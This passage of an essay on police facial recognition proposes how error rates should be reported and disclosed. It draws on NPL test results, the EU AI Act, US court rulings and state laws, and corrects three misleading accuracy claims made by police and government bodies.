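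The limit on the false alert rate should also specify a watchlist size. At low error rates, the size of the watchlist affects the number of false alerts about as much as the number of people scanned does, although the College of Policing writes that it has less effect. At a threshold of 45, NPL forecasts a false alert rate for Black women of 0.5% with 18,000 images on the watchlist, which exceeds the limit, and 0.05% with 1,800, which meets it.

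Reports to a senior officer don't automatically reach the public. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes a press release about fixed cameras in Croydon, in which the Metropolitan Police claimed "just one false alert" among almost half a million people. The force hadn't released the full evaluation, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

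The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes both live and retrospective face search as high-risk but exempts ordinary verification, such as unlocking a phone. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, report performance for particular groups of people.

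These instructions go first to the police force that uses the system, not to the suspect or the public. The Act also doesn't clearly require a number for each condition. A provider might argue that a sentence such as "accuracy may fall in poor light" is enough. A buyer could prevent this by asking for the actual error rates in the contract.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A police force can already ask for the same information.

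### What US defendants can find out

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court considered what a defendant may learn about a search that led to him. New York police had run an image from a robbery investigation through face recognition and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him from a set of photographs. His lawyers asked for the name of the software, its error rates and how they were calculated, the original and edited probe images, the other candidates, and the analyst's qualifications.

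The court sided with the defence, reasoning that the technology was new and that nobody could tell whether the information would help the defendant without seeing it. The other candidates might well have helped the defence, since any of them could be the real robber. The ruling covered only access to information and didn't decide whether face recognition is reliable or whether a jury may hear about a match.

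All US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defence, but they may not recognise a candidate list as such evidence. Some states have therefore written specific rules. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, requires prosecutors to name each system used, describe the databases searched and disclose the results that led to further investigation. A defendant who knows the software's name can look up its test results. But a rule limited to results that police followed up could leave out the candidates they ignored.

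Washington State requires agencies to tell defendants about a face recognition search in good time before trial. Agencies must also publish a report that covers false matches and explains how they will deal with any independently measured error rate above 1%. That threshold is of little use without specifying the type of error. A false match rate just under 1% would return nearly 10,000 strangers from a database of a million people, whereas a false negative identification rate of 1% would be excellent for camera stills.

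Disclosure before trial also comes too late for many people. Most US convictions follow a guilty plea, and Robert Dillon was arrested before any court could examine the search. According to his complaint, the application for his arrest warrant included the 93% score but left out evidence in his favour. The judge who decides on a warrant therefore needs the same information as the defence.

### A model report

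The table shows what a report could look like for a British police force that searches the Police National Database and also uses Corsight's software for live recognition. The figures come from NPL's tests. "Not tested" means that NPL's test of that software didn't cover the condition.

| Condition | Software and threshold | Database | People; searches | TPIR (95% interval) | FPIR (95% interval) | Failures to extract | Results by group |
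|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear portraits, phone pictures and selfies | Cognitec 5.5; 0.80 | About 180,000 custody photographs of 116,000 people, equally from six groups | 401; 3,513 mated, 3,914 non-mated | 99.0% (97.5–99.7%) | 2.7% (1.7–3.7%) | 1, after staff marked the eyes in 28 probes | FPIR 0.0% (white men) to 9.9% (Black women) |
| The same images | Cognitec 5.5; 0.90 | The same | The same | 91.9% (90–93%) | 0% (0–0.7%) | The same | TPIR 83.0% (Black men) to 99.0% (Asian men) |
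| Stills from security and doorbell cameras | Cognitec 5.5 | – | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Photographs of a screen | Cognitec 5.5 | – | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Photographs taken many years apart | Cognitec 5.5 | – | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sketches, edited images and stand-ins | Cognitec 5.5 | – | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
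| Identical twins | Cognitec 5.5 | As in the first row | One pair | Neither mistaken for the other when both were in the database | Left out of the results | None reported | Too few people |
| Poor custody photograph of the suspect | Cognitec 5.5 | – | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Street video, bright sun | Corsight Apollo 4; 55 | Watchlist of about 180,000, from the same photographs | 401; 3,988 walks, each used as mated and non-mated | 89.3% (87.5–91.1%) | 0.17% (0.04–0.5%) | Counted as misses, number not given | TPIR 86.5% (white men) to 94.3% (Black men); only three people caused false alerts |
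| Street video, darkness or rain | Corsight Apollo 4 | – | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The intervals are approximate. The one for TPIR in the first row counts each volunteer as a single search, which is cautious.

The table has gaps beyond the rows marked "not tested". The Home Office hasn't published the threshold that police use for the national database, so the table gives results for clear photographs at two settings, and police may use neither. The national database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database. A police force should print its own threshold and a forecast for its own database next to the test results, and label the forecast as such.

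Figures from other software or an outdated version don't belong in the empty rows, but they can go in a separate note as a rough guide to which conditions are hard. Examples include NIST's miss rates for photographs taken 12 years apart and the results of a 2013 experiment that ran sketches through an older Cognitec system.

The table would be more useful with another column showing the share of actual searches in each condition, taken from the search log. If 70% of a force's probes are camera stills, a reader would see that the test doesn't cover most of its searches. Many forces can't fill in this column yet. According to Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate's 2026 report found that forces weren't recording how they used retrospective search.

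### What should accompany a single result

To judge how far to trust a name returned by a search, an investigator needs the details of that search as well as a table of error rates. The Home Office says police treat search results as intelligence, not evidence. That label is right, but it is the same whether the search used a sharp passport photograph or a blurred frame from a car park. The invented example below includes the details of the search.

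| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Probe image | Frame exported from a shop's video; 22 pixels between the eyes, head turned to the side |
| Changes to the image | Cropped; nothing added |
| Other searches in the case | Two more frames; this candidate wasn't on either list |
| Software and database | Name and version; 19 million images |
| Threshold and list length | No threshold; 50 candidates |
| This candidate | Ranked third with a score of 0.71; first place scored 0.74 and last place 0.66 |
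| Other images of the candidate | Two in the database; neither on the list |
| Error rates for this kind of probe | Not tested |
| Human review | Two trained reviewers working separately; one said "possible match", the other was unsure |
| Status | A lead that needs independent evidence |

The full sheet shows that this is a weak lead, because two other people resembled the probe more closely and the search didn't return the candidate's other photographs. An investigator who received only the name and the score would probably think it a decent lead.

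The bare score could be replaced by something easier to interpret. Let $\text{FMR}(s)$ be the share of comparisons between different people that score at least $s$, measured on the same kind of probe. In a database of $N$ images, the number of strangers' images expected to score as high as the candidate is

$$N \times \text{FMR}(s)$$

If one comparison in 5 million reaches the candidate's score, a database of 19 million images should contain about four strangers' images that do so by chance. "We would expect about four wrong matches this good" is a much better warning than "71%". This estimate is only as reliable as the measured FMR. If nobody has tested that kind of image, the sheet should include a note to that effect instead of a rate measured on portraits. Relatives of the suspect can also score far higher than the average stranger.

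A court needs this sheet and the material to check it: the original probe, every edited version, the whole candidate list with scores, and the log of searches. The candidate list contains the faces of people who have done nothing wrong. A judge can protect them by letting only the lawyers and their experts see it.

### Objections

Almost nothing in such a report would expose trade secrets, though vendors may object that it would. ISO/IEC designed its tests to use a system's scores and decisions, without detailed knowledge of the algorithm. NPL published Cognitec's error rates at five thresholds without revealing how the software works. Source code and training data are harder cases, though a tester doesn't need the training data if the test uses volunteers whose photographs have never been online. If a contract forbids publishing test results, the agency should negotiate a different one.

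Cost is a more serious problem. A reasonably precise miss rate takes about 860 people in each condition, but a tester can photograph the same 860 people in ten conditions instead of recruiting 8,600. British forces also share one national database, so a single test can serve all of them. Some conditions would still be expensive to test. A test of ageing needs old photographs of the same people, and a realistic test of sketches needs witnesses who have had time to forget. An agency could start with the kinds of image that make up most of its searches and write "not tested" in the other rows.

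Old test results are the relevant ones while police still use the tested version, as they did with Cognitec 5.5, so a report can be useful even if its numbers are out of date by the time anyone reads them.

 

Repeating a test is also much cheaper than building one. NPL photographed and filmed 401 volunteers in 2022 and has used images of them to test software from four vendors. The images must be kept secret from vendors, who could otherwise tune their products to them. A common file format would make updates easier still, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Machine-readable test data for biometric testing and reporting* (2022) provides one for test reports. Each report should name the software version it covers and expire when the software changes.

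The objection I find hardest to answer is that people will read a tested condition as an approved one. If a report lists a 4% hit rate for sketches, a policy might say only that the software was "tested on sketches". Something like this has already happened with bias, when NPL called Corsight's software "equitable" based on seven false alerts and Essex Police then overstated what its two studies had found.

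Separating the measurement from the decision is a partial remedy. Before the test, the agency sets the error rates it would accept for each use. Afterwards it publishes a decision next to each row of the table, such as "may be searched", "may be searched only with a second reviewer" or "may not be searched". Rows marked "not tested" need a decision too, or users will assume there is no known problem. Some people will still quote the table misleadingly, but without it they would rely on the vendor's brochure.

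### Three misleading claims, corrected

The first claim in the table is from POST and concerns live face recognition by the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25. The second is from the Home Office summary of the Cognitec test, and the third is the score a sergeant reported in the Dillon case.

| Claim | Corrected form |
|---|---|
| "The rate of false positives was 0.0003%." | Ten of 2,077 alerts were wrong (0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 0.9%). That is roughly one for every 330,000 faces scanned. The number of wanted people the system missed is unknown. |
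| The algorithm returns a match "in over 99% of searches" if the person is in the database. | With clear photographs of 401 volunteers, a database of 180,000 images and a threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person in 99.0% of searches. It returned a stranger in 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the database, and in 9.9% of those for Black women. NPL didn't test stills from security cameras. |
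| "93% match on facial features" | The software gave Robert Dillon's photograph a score of 93, which is not a probability. The probe was a low-resolution photograph of a face partly in shadow. His rank, the other candidates' scores and the error rate for such images should follow here, or the words "not known". |

The 0.0003% figure is arithmetically correct, but a reader who has just learned that there were 2,077 alerts will probably read it as a share of those alerts, and as such it is about 1,600 times too low. POST also mislabels the 0.6 similarity threshold on some live systems as an "accuracy threshold". Raising this threshold makes the system miss more people.

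The Home Office's claim leaves out the false positives. Its summary says only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups, and gives no rate for any of them. The full NPL report gives the rates, but most readers will stop at the summary, so the summary should state the hit rate and the false positive rate in the same sentence.

A face recognition score is not a probability, so a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of having the right person. Even critics of the police get this wrong. Big Brother Watch rightly objects that officers treat face recognition as proof "rather than a probability score", but an officer who took that wording literally would still misread the score.
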